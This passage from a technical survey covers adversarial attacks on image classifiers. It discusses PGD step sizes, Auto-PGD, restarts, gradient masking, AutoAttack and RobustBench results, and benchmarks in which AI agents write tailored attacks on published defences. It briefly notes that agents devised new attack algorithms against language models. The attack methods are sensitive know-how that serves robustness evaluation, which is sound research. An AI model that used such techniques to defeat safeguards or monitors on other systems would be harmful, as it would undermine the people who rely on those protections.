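| 0.04 | 0.2144 | 0.7496 |
| 0.15 | 0.5400 | 0.7475 |
| 0.3 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |

The maximum loss is 0.75. Steps of 0.3 work best for an attack with four steps, and steps of 0.04 for one with a hundred. With steps of 0.3, the loss alternates between 0.74 and 0.71 once the second pixel has reached its limit, so an attack that returns its last image may return one with the lower loss.

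### Why a large number of steps proves little

In a real image, thousands of pixels can oscillate at once, and the loss levels off below its maximum. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained networks. The loss soon stopped rising for all but the smallest step sizes, which didn't give better final results. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

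Even so, papers often present a flat curve as evidence that the attack is as strong as it can be. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training that reuses earlier adversarial examples, reports such a curve for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. But the flat curve shows only that this attack, with this step size and loss, has stopped improving. For another network trained with the same method, robust accuracy was 52.97% under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, and 49.79% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore overstated that network's robust accuracy by about three points, an error that a flat curve would not reveal.

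But ten steps can be far too few. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features from which a simple classifier predicts the label. Most had no defence, so the budgets were tiny. They counted an image as surviving if its true class still scored higher than the class that had been its closest competitor on the clean image. For one encoder, ViT-B/16, under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, 60.1% of images survived ten steps and only 8.4% survived 200. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.375/255, going from 10 to 100 steps lowered survival by 1.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the encoder.

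The ten-step ℓ2 result did not predict which encoders would fail with more steps. Its rank correlation with the drop between 10 and 200 steps was −0.006. More steps could also reverse the ranking of two encoders. In a test that counted ordinary misclassifications, DeiT3 still classified 74.0% of images correctly after ten steps, compared with 60.7% for EfficientNet-B0. After a hundred steps, DeiT3 had fallen to 55.7%, below EfficientNet-B0's 58.0%.

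Four robust encoders lost no more accuracy at 200 steps than at 10. This is weak evidence that ten steps are enough for robust networks in general, because the perturbation budget was small for these encoders and their images had a lot of margin left. The figures in *MemLoss* are better evidence that long runs add little against adversarially trained networks, because they were measured on such a network at a normal budget. Long runs also take much more compute. Huang and colleagues recorded 2.15 GPU-hours for 10 steps and 41.03 for 200.

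There is little evidence on whether the loss curve gives more information than the final accuracy. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, but the losses and accuracies compared come from attacks with different ε. The study attacked two small adversarially trained networks with 20 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. At ε = 0.1, the networks' final losses differed by only 0.052, which is consistent with their similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. The accuracies Durgule cites, 8.35% and 68.24%, were measured at ε = 0.2.

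### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein proposed as a remedy for fixed step sizes, starts with very large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of steps, N. Write η for the current step size, x_k for the current image and x_(k−1) for the one before it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set η to 2ε. Take one clipped sign step from the starting image, and store whichever of the two images has the higher loss.
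2. In each later step, compute an ordinary sign step: z = clip( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) ).
3. Go three quarters of the way to z and add a quarter of the previous move: x_(k+1) = clip( x_k + 0.75·(z − x_k) + 0.25·(x_k − x_(k−1)) ).
4. If the new image has the highest loss so far, store it as the best image.
5. At certain steps, called checkpoints, test whether progress has stalled. If so, halve η and continue from the best image.

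The budget allows each pixel a range of width 2ε, so a sign step of size 2ε moves any pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range. Momentum, which reuses part of the previous move, makes these jumps smaller.

In the two-pixel example with ε = 1, the attack first moves to (1, 1). The first pixel's gradient there is −1, so a plain step of size 2 would move that pixel to −1, where the loss is −1.5. Auto-PGD instead moves it to 1 + 0.75·(−2) + 0.25·1 = −0.25. The next step moves it to 0.375, where the loss is 0.734. The one after returns it to 1 and lowers the loss to 0.5, but the attack has saved the image with the higher loss.

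The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For N = 100, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack thus spends a long early phase exploring the whole region with large steps, and can shrink them quickly later. With ε = 8, η starts at 16 levels and can be as small as 0.125 levels after step 93.

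At a checkpoint, either of two conditions halves the step:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first 22 steps, for instance, at least 17 must raise it to avoid a halving.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step there.

The rule about the best loss detects when the attack is stuck in a loop, even if most steps raise the loss. For example, if the attack cycles through five images, the loss can rise four times and then drop back to its starting value, so 80% of the steps raise the loss but the attack makes no overall progress.

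Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. These used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. They ran the comparison with each of three losses: cross-entropy, the CW loss (the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit) and the DLR loss, which divides that difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

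| Loss | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 was most often the best of the six versions. Auto-PGD improved on its average by one to two points.

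The effect of step size varies widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, PGD without momentum left 44.93% accuracy with steps of ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε, and Auto-PGD left 44.56%, so the choice of setting made little difference. On another CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with the DLR loss and the same three step sizes left 54.84%, 49.01% and 35.15%, a range of almost 20 points.

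Auto-PGD did worse than plain PGD on that second network, though by less than two points. On most of the networks where it did worse, 2ε was the best fixed step. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient carefully no longer helps. Huge steps would then work better because they are effectively a random search partly guided by the gradient.

### Stopping an attack that repeats itself

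A practical advantage of a fixed step size is that a tester can often tell early that the attack will fail. With steps of 0.3, the two-pixel attack is at (0.6, 1) after four steps, at (0.3, 1) after five and back at (0.6, 1) after six, and it alternates between these two positions from then on.

Doldo and colleagues added a stopping rule to PGD. Their version starts at the clean image and, after every step, stores a hash, a short code computed from the perturbation. It stops when the network mislabels the image or a perturbation repeats.

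Stopping at the first repeated image gives the same result as running all the steps. Each image depends only on the one before it, because the network, the label and the step size stay fixed and the attack has no momentum. Once an image recurs, the attack can only repeat the same sequence of images, all of which the network has already classified correctly. This reasoning doesn't apply to Auto-PGD, whose next image also depends on the previous move and the current step size, or to networks with random components.

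The equivalence also assumes that a full run counts as a success if the image at any step is adversarial. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, doesn't check for success at intermediate steps. A tester who checks only the final image can miss an adversarial example from an earlier step.

Real attacks repeat sooner than the number of possible images would suggest. With steps of ε/4 from the clean image, a pixel can usually take only nine values, but thousands of pixels have far too many combinations for an attack to exhaust. The proposed explanation is that the gradient keeps pointing at a peak outside the budget, so each step overshoots, clipping brings the image back, and the attack alternates between two points on the boundary. Doldo and colleagues also saw longer loops, more often on CIFAR images than on ImageNet.

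They tested the method on 12 networks trained for robustness, with steps of ε/4 and at most 1,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was the same with and without early stopping on all 12, but the savings varied widely:

| Dataset | Steps saved on each network |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46%, 95%, 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2%, 2%, 96%, 96% |

On one ImageNet network, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. The attack took a median of three steps on images where it succeeded, and a median of 82 steps to start repeating on images where it failed. On the two CIFAR-100 networks with almost no savings, storing and checking the hashes made the test very slightly slower. The method helps most in long runs. With a limit of 100 steps, it still saved 20% to 60% in several cases, but an attack of 20 steps will usually end before it repeats.

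Doldo and colleagues also argue, reasonably, that the original comparison was unfair to PGD, because a fixed-step run that has started looping could use its remaining steps from a new starting point. Their finding that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD is much less convincing. On four of seven CIFAR networks, their Auto-PGD runs left robust accuracy 7 to 11.5 points higher than PGD did. Croce and Hein had tested one of those four networks at the same budget. Auto-PGD left its robust accuracy at 61.47% in the original test and 69.35% in the new one, while the two papers' PGD results differ by less than 0.2 points. Something probably went wrong in the later Auto-PGD runs. On the other three networks, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and Auto-PGD was stronger on two.

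### What random restarts buy

A restart gives the attack another chance to find a peak it missed, which extra steps can't do once the attack is looping. An image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds, so the tester should not average the runs. If one run succeeds on half of the test images and a second run succeeds on the other half, the average robust accuracy is 50%, but the combined robust accuracy is 0%.

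Each restart costs another full run on every image that has survived so far. The measurements in *MemLoss* allow a comparison between spending computation on restarts and spending it on steps, for the same network:

| Attack | Most steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 52.23% |
| 40 steps, 5 starts | 200 | 51.94% |
| 40 steps, 10 starts | 400 | 51.86% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 51.82% |
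| 200 steps, 1 start | 200 | 52.13% |
| 1,000 steps, 1 start | 1,000 | 52.10% |

Restarts were the better use of the computation, though neither option changed the result much. The first four extra starts gained 0.29 points, and the next fifteen gained another 0.12.

Doldo and colleagues found equally small gains from restarts. They restarted PGD from a new random point whenever it began to repeat, up to 500 steps per image, and compared this with a single run that stopped at the first repetition. Across seven CIFAR networks, the restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and on two networks they raised it by a few hundredths of a point. They also took up to 14 times as many steps on surviving images. Restarts can matter more on other networks, such as the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, where they lowered accuracy by almost three points.

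In recent tests, restarts have mostly not changed how networks rank in robustness. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares vision networks that use standard attention, which weighs parts of an image against each other, with networks that use a newer variant called differential attention. Three random starts per image raised the attack success rate for both types, and the networks with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as the others at every budget.

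Huang and colleagues measured how much further ten steps lower the true class's lead than one step does. Across 20 encoders, they report a rank correlation above 0.97 between the results with one restart and with five. This is less direct evidence than a correlation between robust accuracies would be.

Giving one network more restarts than another could still reverse their order when their scores are close. Under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, the method that *MemLoss* proposes scored 52.97%, and MART, another form of adversarial training, scored 52.71%. This gap of 0.26 points is smaller than the 0.41-point difference that restarts alone made in the table above.

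### Settings to expect in a paper

Papers usually write the number of steps after the attack's name, so PGD-20 means PGD with twenty steps. The name leaves out the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. A step size of ε/4 is common, which is 2/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255.

PGD-10 with steps of ε/4 is typical in adversarial training, where the attack has to run on every batch of images. Its steps total 2.5ε, enough to reach any point within the budget, and it quickly fools an undefended network at an ordinary budget. However, it can miss failures that take more steps to appear. On ViT-B/16, most of the images that survived ten steps were misclassified with 200.

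PGD-20 is common in evaluation. Durgule used it with steps of ε/4 and three restarts. *MemLoss* used PGD-20 on the test images to choose the most robust version of each network during training. A PGD-20 score on those images would overstate robustness, because the chosen version may be one on which that attack happened to do badly. *MemLoss* used AutoAttack for its main results, which reduces the problem.

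A longer attack with several restarts, such as 40 steps and five starts, removes most of the error that comes from too few steps or an unlucky starting point. It doesn't correct errors caused by the loss or the gradients. In the same experiments, accuracy under this attack was 52.71% for MART and 51.72% for TRADES, another well-known form of adversarial training. AutoAttack reversed the order, with 47.22% for MART and 48.84% for TRADES.

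A step of ε/4 is a sensible default for networks with usable gradients, but testing only one step size doesn't show whether the gradients are usable. On the defence where a step of 2ε left 35.15% of images correctly classified, a step of ε/4 left 49.01%, even with 100 steps and five restarts. Repeating the attack with a much larger step would have exposed the problem.

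## When the attack fails on a model that is not robust

An iterative sign attack finds adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is zero, wrong or random, the attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist well within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. A network with masked gradients scores well under PGD without being robust, and running the same attack for longer usually doesn't help.

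The best-known study of the problem is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It covers nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Their creators claimed, without proof, that the defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The masking had several causes, and each needs its own remedy.

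### A loss gradient that rounds to zero

In the cross-entropy gradient, the true class's logit has a weight of 1 − p_y, where p_y is that class's probability, and every other logit has a weight equal to its own class's probability. When the network gives the true class a probability near 1, all of these weights are near zero, so the gradient is tiny. In exact arithmetic, its size wouldn't affect a sign attack, because the sign of a tiny number is still 1 or −1. But networks usually compute in single precision, a 32-bit number format that rounds very small numbers to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change the image.

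Multiplying the cat picture's logits (4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship) by 10 lowers the probability of "dog" to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Single precision rounds 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1, so 1 − p_y becomes zero and the attack loses the part of the gradient that lowers the true class's logit. With a factor of 100, the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number the format can hold, and the entire gradient is zero. The label is still "cat" in both cases, because multiplying the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order.

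Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was almost completely ineffective. Rescaling the logits was enough to make the attack work. Rescaling doesn't change the label the network gives to any image, so the true robust accuracy stayed the same and only the measured robust accuracy changed.

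On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Accuracy fell only to 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which would make the network look almost perfectly robust, but it fell to 40.22% under AutoAttack. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 43.17%, so it did not greatly overstate the network's robustness, but a tester who ran only a standard attack would have.

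### Losses that don't depend on confidence

Replacing the loss is easier than dividing the logits, because the right divisor differs from network to network. The CW loss, or logit margin, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident.

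The DLR loss (short for difference of logits ratio) divides this margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. For the cat picture, the three losses behave as follows:

| Logits for cat, dog and ship | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 9, 7, 5 (5 added to each) | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 40, 20, 0 (each multiplied by 10) | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

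Adding a constant to every logit changes none of the losses. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes the cross-entropy and the margin but not the DLR. The DLR is therefore unchanged by both operations, as is the predicted label. The margin's dependence on scale is mostly harmless for a sign attack, since a gradient ten times as large has the same signs, but Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient.

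In a comparison on 43 networks, attacks using the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower. Cross-entropy failed more badly. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 93.52% of clean images correctly, and Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to only 89.48% with cross-entropy but to 0.49% with the DLR loss.

For a targeted attack, the numerator of the ratio uses the target class's logit instead of the highest wrong-class logit. If the denominator stayed the same and the target had the third-highest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient would be zero. To avoid this, the targeted version replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

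Another fix keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe a loss called MIFPE, which divides all logits by the gap between the two highest before computing the cross-entropy. For example, logits of 40, 20 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the true class's probability from a value indistinguishable from 1 to 0.67.

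### Operations without a useful derivative

Many defences process the image before passing it to the network. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But moving a pixel from 47 to 49 changes its rounded value from 32 to 64, so an attacker can still influence the network even where the gradient is zero.

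Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence, so the attack always works with the true output. The backward pass replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. JPEG compression, for example, returns an image much like the one it receives, so the backward pass can treat it as returning the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. When they used the smooth substitute in both passes, the attack worked far worse or not at all.

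One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, represents each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper that introduced it reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training, against an attack designed for these discrete inputs. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training, which used the weaker discrete attack and so did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

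A long chain of differentiable operations can hinder the attack just as badly, because the gradient may vanish or explode as it is propagated back. PixelDefend uses an image-generating model to replace each input with a more probable image nearby, one pixel at a time. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and described an attack through the whole process as impractical. BPDA, which avoids differentiating through that process, reduced accuracy to 9%. The study's partial success was against a similar defence, Defense-GAN, which the attack fooled on 45% of MNIST images.

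Some newer defences of this kind clean the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) lists incorrect gradients through these steps as a separate source of masking. Masking isn't universal, though. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it. One lost its apparent robustness under attacks designed to get around masking, but two others, whose reconstructions look more realistic, lost little accuracy.

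### Randomness in the model

Some defences crop or resize the image at random, or switch off random parts of the network. Each forward pass then uses a slightly different classifier, so the gradient from one pass doesn't match the classifier used in the next. An attack can address this with expectation over transformation, which means computing the gradient several times at every step and following the average.

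One of the nine defences enlarged each ImageNet image from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size below 331 × 331 and then padded it at random. Its designers' strongest attack, optimised against a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

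Another defence dropped random neurons. It was originally tested with a single gradient step, which is particularly uninformative here because its gradient depends on one random draw of neurons. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at the same perturbation budget.

Cross-entropy has an advantage against randomised defences. An image that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next random draw. Maximising cross-entropy makes this less likely because it keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the label has changed. Croce and Hein found it slightly more effective than the DLR loss on most of the randomised networks they tested.

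### Training against a single step

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without any special component. One example is Kurakin and colleagues' network, which withstood the one-step attack it was trained on but not the iterated version. One-step training shows the network a single perturbed version of each image, computed from the gradient at the clean image. The network can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the loss surface so that this gradient points in a harmless direction. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so this distortion is much less effective against it.

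When this happens suddenly during training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. It remains a problem because one-step training takes much less compute than training with PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies a fast training method that beat its competitors on CIFAR-10 when it didn't collapse, but half of its runs did. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The study ran a ten-step PGD attack after every pass through the training data, which takes little compute and can detect a collapse that the training loss doesn't reveal.

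Multi-step adversarial training doesn't rule out masking either. *Auto-ART* cites work that found masking in networks trained with one such method, TRADES, under certain settings.

### AutoAttack

A tester often doesn't know which of these problems a network has. Croce and Hein therefore combined attacks that tend to fail for different reasons. AutoAttack runs four in a fixed order, and each attack sees only the images that survived the earlier ones:

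1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where the other attacks maximise a loss within the budget. It treats the logits as linear near the current image and moves towards the boundary with each of nine target classes.
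4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 forward passes and no gradients.

The settings are the same for every network, so researchers who evaluate their own defence can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones, whether on purpose or not.

The 2020 re-test covered more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Besides 13 of the 49 networks without random components, seven of nine evaluations of randomised networks lost more than ten points, with Auto-PGD averaging 20 gradients per step. The results of the individual attacks on the 49 networks explain why the combination works:

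| Attack | Networks on which it beat the published figure | Worst gap to the best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

Each attack apart from the targeted Auto-PGD was hopeless on at least one network, but never all on the same one.

Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on most CIFAR-10 networks, but it was needed on a few. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output can change abruptly as the image changes. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. Robust accuracy was 39.99% and 32.34% under the two versions of Auto-PGD and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB found no adversarial examples. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. This was still an overestimate, because Square Attack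 alone, with twice the queries and ten restarts, lowered it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein therefore present AutoAttack as a minimum test.

### Cheaper attacks since 2024

AutoAttack is slow, mainly because of the images that survive. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, measured what each part contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Here are their results at ε = 8/255, without random starts or gradient averaging, for an adversarially trained network and one with masked gradients. Success rates are shares of all images, and query counts are averages per image.

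| Attacks run | Robust network: success | Queries | Masked network: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| First two | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| First three | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| All four | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the robust network, the two Auto-PGD attacks found every failure that the full test found, with about a fifth of the queries. Two other robust networks gave nearly the same result. On the masked network, leaving out Square Attack would have missed 11 percentage points of failures. The shorter test is therefore safe for networks without masking, but a tester may not know whether a network has masking until Square Attack has run. The shorter test suits repeated tests during development better than the final evaluation of a new kind of defence.

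A single attack can come even closer to AutoAttack on well-behaved networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logit margin with a probability margin, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class and p_y is the probability of the true class. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two other gradients, one that lowers the true class and raises all the wrong classes, and one that concentrates on the strongest wrong class. The paper's probability margin attack (PMA) takes 100 steps of decreasing size and uses only one of the two terms for the first 25.

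PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 leading CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks tested, in about 3% of the running time. Combined with a targeted Auto-PGD attack, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in 25% of the running time. An ensemble of 17 attacks, which needs far more computation, lowered the results for ten CIFAR-10 networks by 0.07 to 0.99 points compared with AutoAttack. Much more computation would therefore barely change the results for these networks.

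That evidence comes only from adversarially trained networks and may not carry over to others. The probability margin uses softmax probabilities, as cross-entropy does, so its gradient also rounds to zero when p_y is very close to 1. PMA's results on leading networks therefore don't show that it would have worked on the defence whose logits had to be rescaled.

### Checks that reveal masking

Athalye and colleagues list several results that can't occur if an attack is working properly. A tester can check for them without knowing how the defence works.

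With a large enough budget, an attack must succeed on every image. At ε = 128/255 it can already turn any picture into the same uniform grey, to which the classifier can give only one label, and at ε = 255/255 it can turn any picture into any other. If the classifier still labels some images correctly at that budget, the attack has failed to find perturbations that exist. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers that read ballots, an iterative sign attack with momentum and cross-entropy left one network with 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255. Every iterative attack in the study that used cross-entropy showed signs of masking on that type of network, so the study refined Auto-PGD instead of relying on those results.

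Success should also rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A success rate that levels off well below 100% suggests that the attack can't use the larger budget.

A good iterative attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM, because FGSM's result is itself a point within the budget. If FGSM does more damage, the iterative attack has probably become stuck. Steps that are too small produce the same symptom, so the tester should rule them out before attributing the result to the network.

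If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the gradients are misleading, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients. In the thermometer encoding paper, for example, adversarial examples made on another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Similarly, if a gradient attack finds no adversarial example for an image, drawing 100,000 or more random points within the budget shouldn't find one either.

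A gradient-free attack that beats gradient attacks narrowly is weaker evidence that a model is not robust than one that beats them by a wide margin. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's test. One of those networks has a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, and the best gradient attack reduced it to 94.88%. The gradients hid adversarial examples for about 1% of the images, but the network was robust.

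Passing every check doesn't prove that gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that papers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argue that the five signs don't cover every case of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same when they published the list.

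Papers still use the checks this way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares a network with and without the proposed defence under PGD attacks of increasing strength. The gap between the two stays constant, which the paper takes as further evidence against masking. This is some evidence, since masking often makes the gap shrink under stronger attacks. But all of these attacks use the same loss and gradients, so they can't reveal a fault in either.

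### An attack tailored to one defence

A standard attack can fail against a defence even when the gradients are correct, if the attack maximises the wrong objective. Yu and colleagues describe a recent example, a defence based on dummy classes.

A CIFAR-10 network of this kind has 20 outputs, one real and one dummy output for each class. It is trained to classify clean images of cats as "cat" and adversarial ones as "dummy cat". When the network is in use, both count as "cat". Suppose an attack lowers the "cat" logit to 1 and the "dummy cat" logit rises to 5, while the "dog" logit is 3. The attack has optimized its loss, but the final label is still "cat".

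To succeed, an attack must bring both cat outputs below some other class. The tailored attack, DAWA, adds one loss for the real class and one for its dummy, and adjusts their weights as it runs. Both are cross-entropy losses with the MIFPE rescaling. On one network with this defence, at ε = 8/255, the attacks left these accuracies:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CW | 71.72% |
| MIFPE | 63.10% |
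| PGD | 60.64% |
| AutoAttack | 56.80% |
| DAWA, 100 steps | 35.60% |
| DAWA, 1,000 steps, with targeted runs | 26.42% |

The CW attack did worst, probably because it raises the score of the highest-scoring class other than the true one, which here is usually the dummy class. In another reported result, DAWA reduced the accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. The much older network from Mądry's group kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the newer defence may be less robust, although the networks differ in other ways.

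Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if someone builds it after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, the attack must change too. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the researchers who propose it have to argue that no attack would succeed.

### Where the rankings stand

RobustBench is a public ranking of more than 120 robust image classifiers. It scores them with AutoAttack and restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that merely disable gradient attacks. Its maintainers also accept results from stronger or tailored attacks, so an entry can drop in the ranking after publication.

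In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's test had 59.53% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. By March 2025, the best of the leading RobustBench entries that Xie and colleagues tested had 71.10% at the same ε and 93.27% on clean images. The best figures under AutoAttack were 42.68% for CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 and 58.31% for ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Later entries may have scored higher. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes accuracy under AutoAttack as the main figure for comparing networks.

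The choice of attack can change the ranking of even the top entries. Among the ten CIFAR-10 entries, a network listed as "Mixing" would have ranked first under PGD with cross-entropy, with 74.96% accuracy against 73.98% for the eventual leader. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 68.06% and it ranked third. On ImageNet, a network of the same name led the next entry by 8 points under PGD but by 1 point under AutoAttack. MIFPE also overestimated the ImageNet network's accuracy, at 62.53% compared with 58.31% under AutoAttack.

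### Tailored attacks written by AI agents

Writing a tailored attack takes an expert's time, so most defences never face one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write these attacks. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent that can read files and run code receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. It succeeds if its attack cuts the network's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. This standard is lenient, because a defence with 90% clean accuracy would count as broken even if it kept 44% accuracy under attack.

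In the first version of the study, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 research defences. The benchmark splits the task into four stages, and the number of defences that reached each one shows where the agent got stuck:

| Stage | Research defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with one FGSM step | 13 |
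| Attack it with many steps | 11 |

Half of the failures came from old or complicated code that the agent couldn't run in the required form. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an older machine learning library. Gradient masking caused most of the later failures. In one case the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in code that returned the sum of the pixels as its gradient, which was useless for an attack. When the gradient existed but pointed in the wrong direction, the agent never found the right fix.

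The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so even a modest success rate could be useful for screening new defences. The success rate also rose quickly. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones.

Those models are now well behind the best available, so the figures are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do at the end of 2026. In a related area, *Claudini* reports that agents with access to more than 30 published methods devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed the existing ones.

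## Attacking a model whose gradients are unavailable

An attacker often can't compute gradients for the network they want to fool. A company that labels photographs over the internet, for example, may return only the labels and keep the network private. The attacker can still run a sign attack on a surrogate model and send the resulting images to the company, whose network will probably mislabel some of them. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to different networks learning similar boundaries between classes.

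A transfer test measures how often adversarial examples built with a surrogate network's gradients fool other networks (the targets). The tester runs the targets on these examples and counts the wrong labels. The same test works for a universal perturbation.

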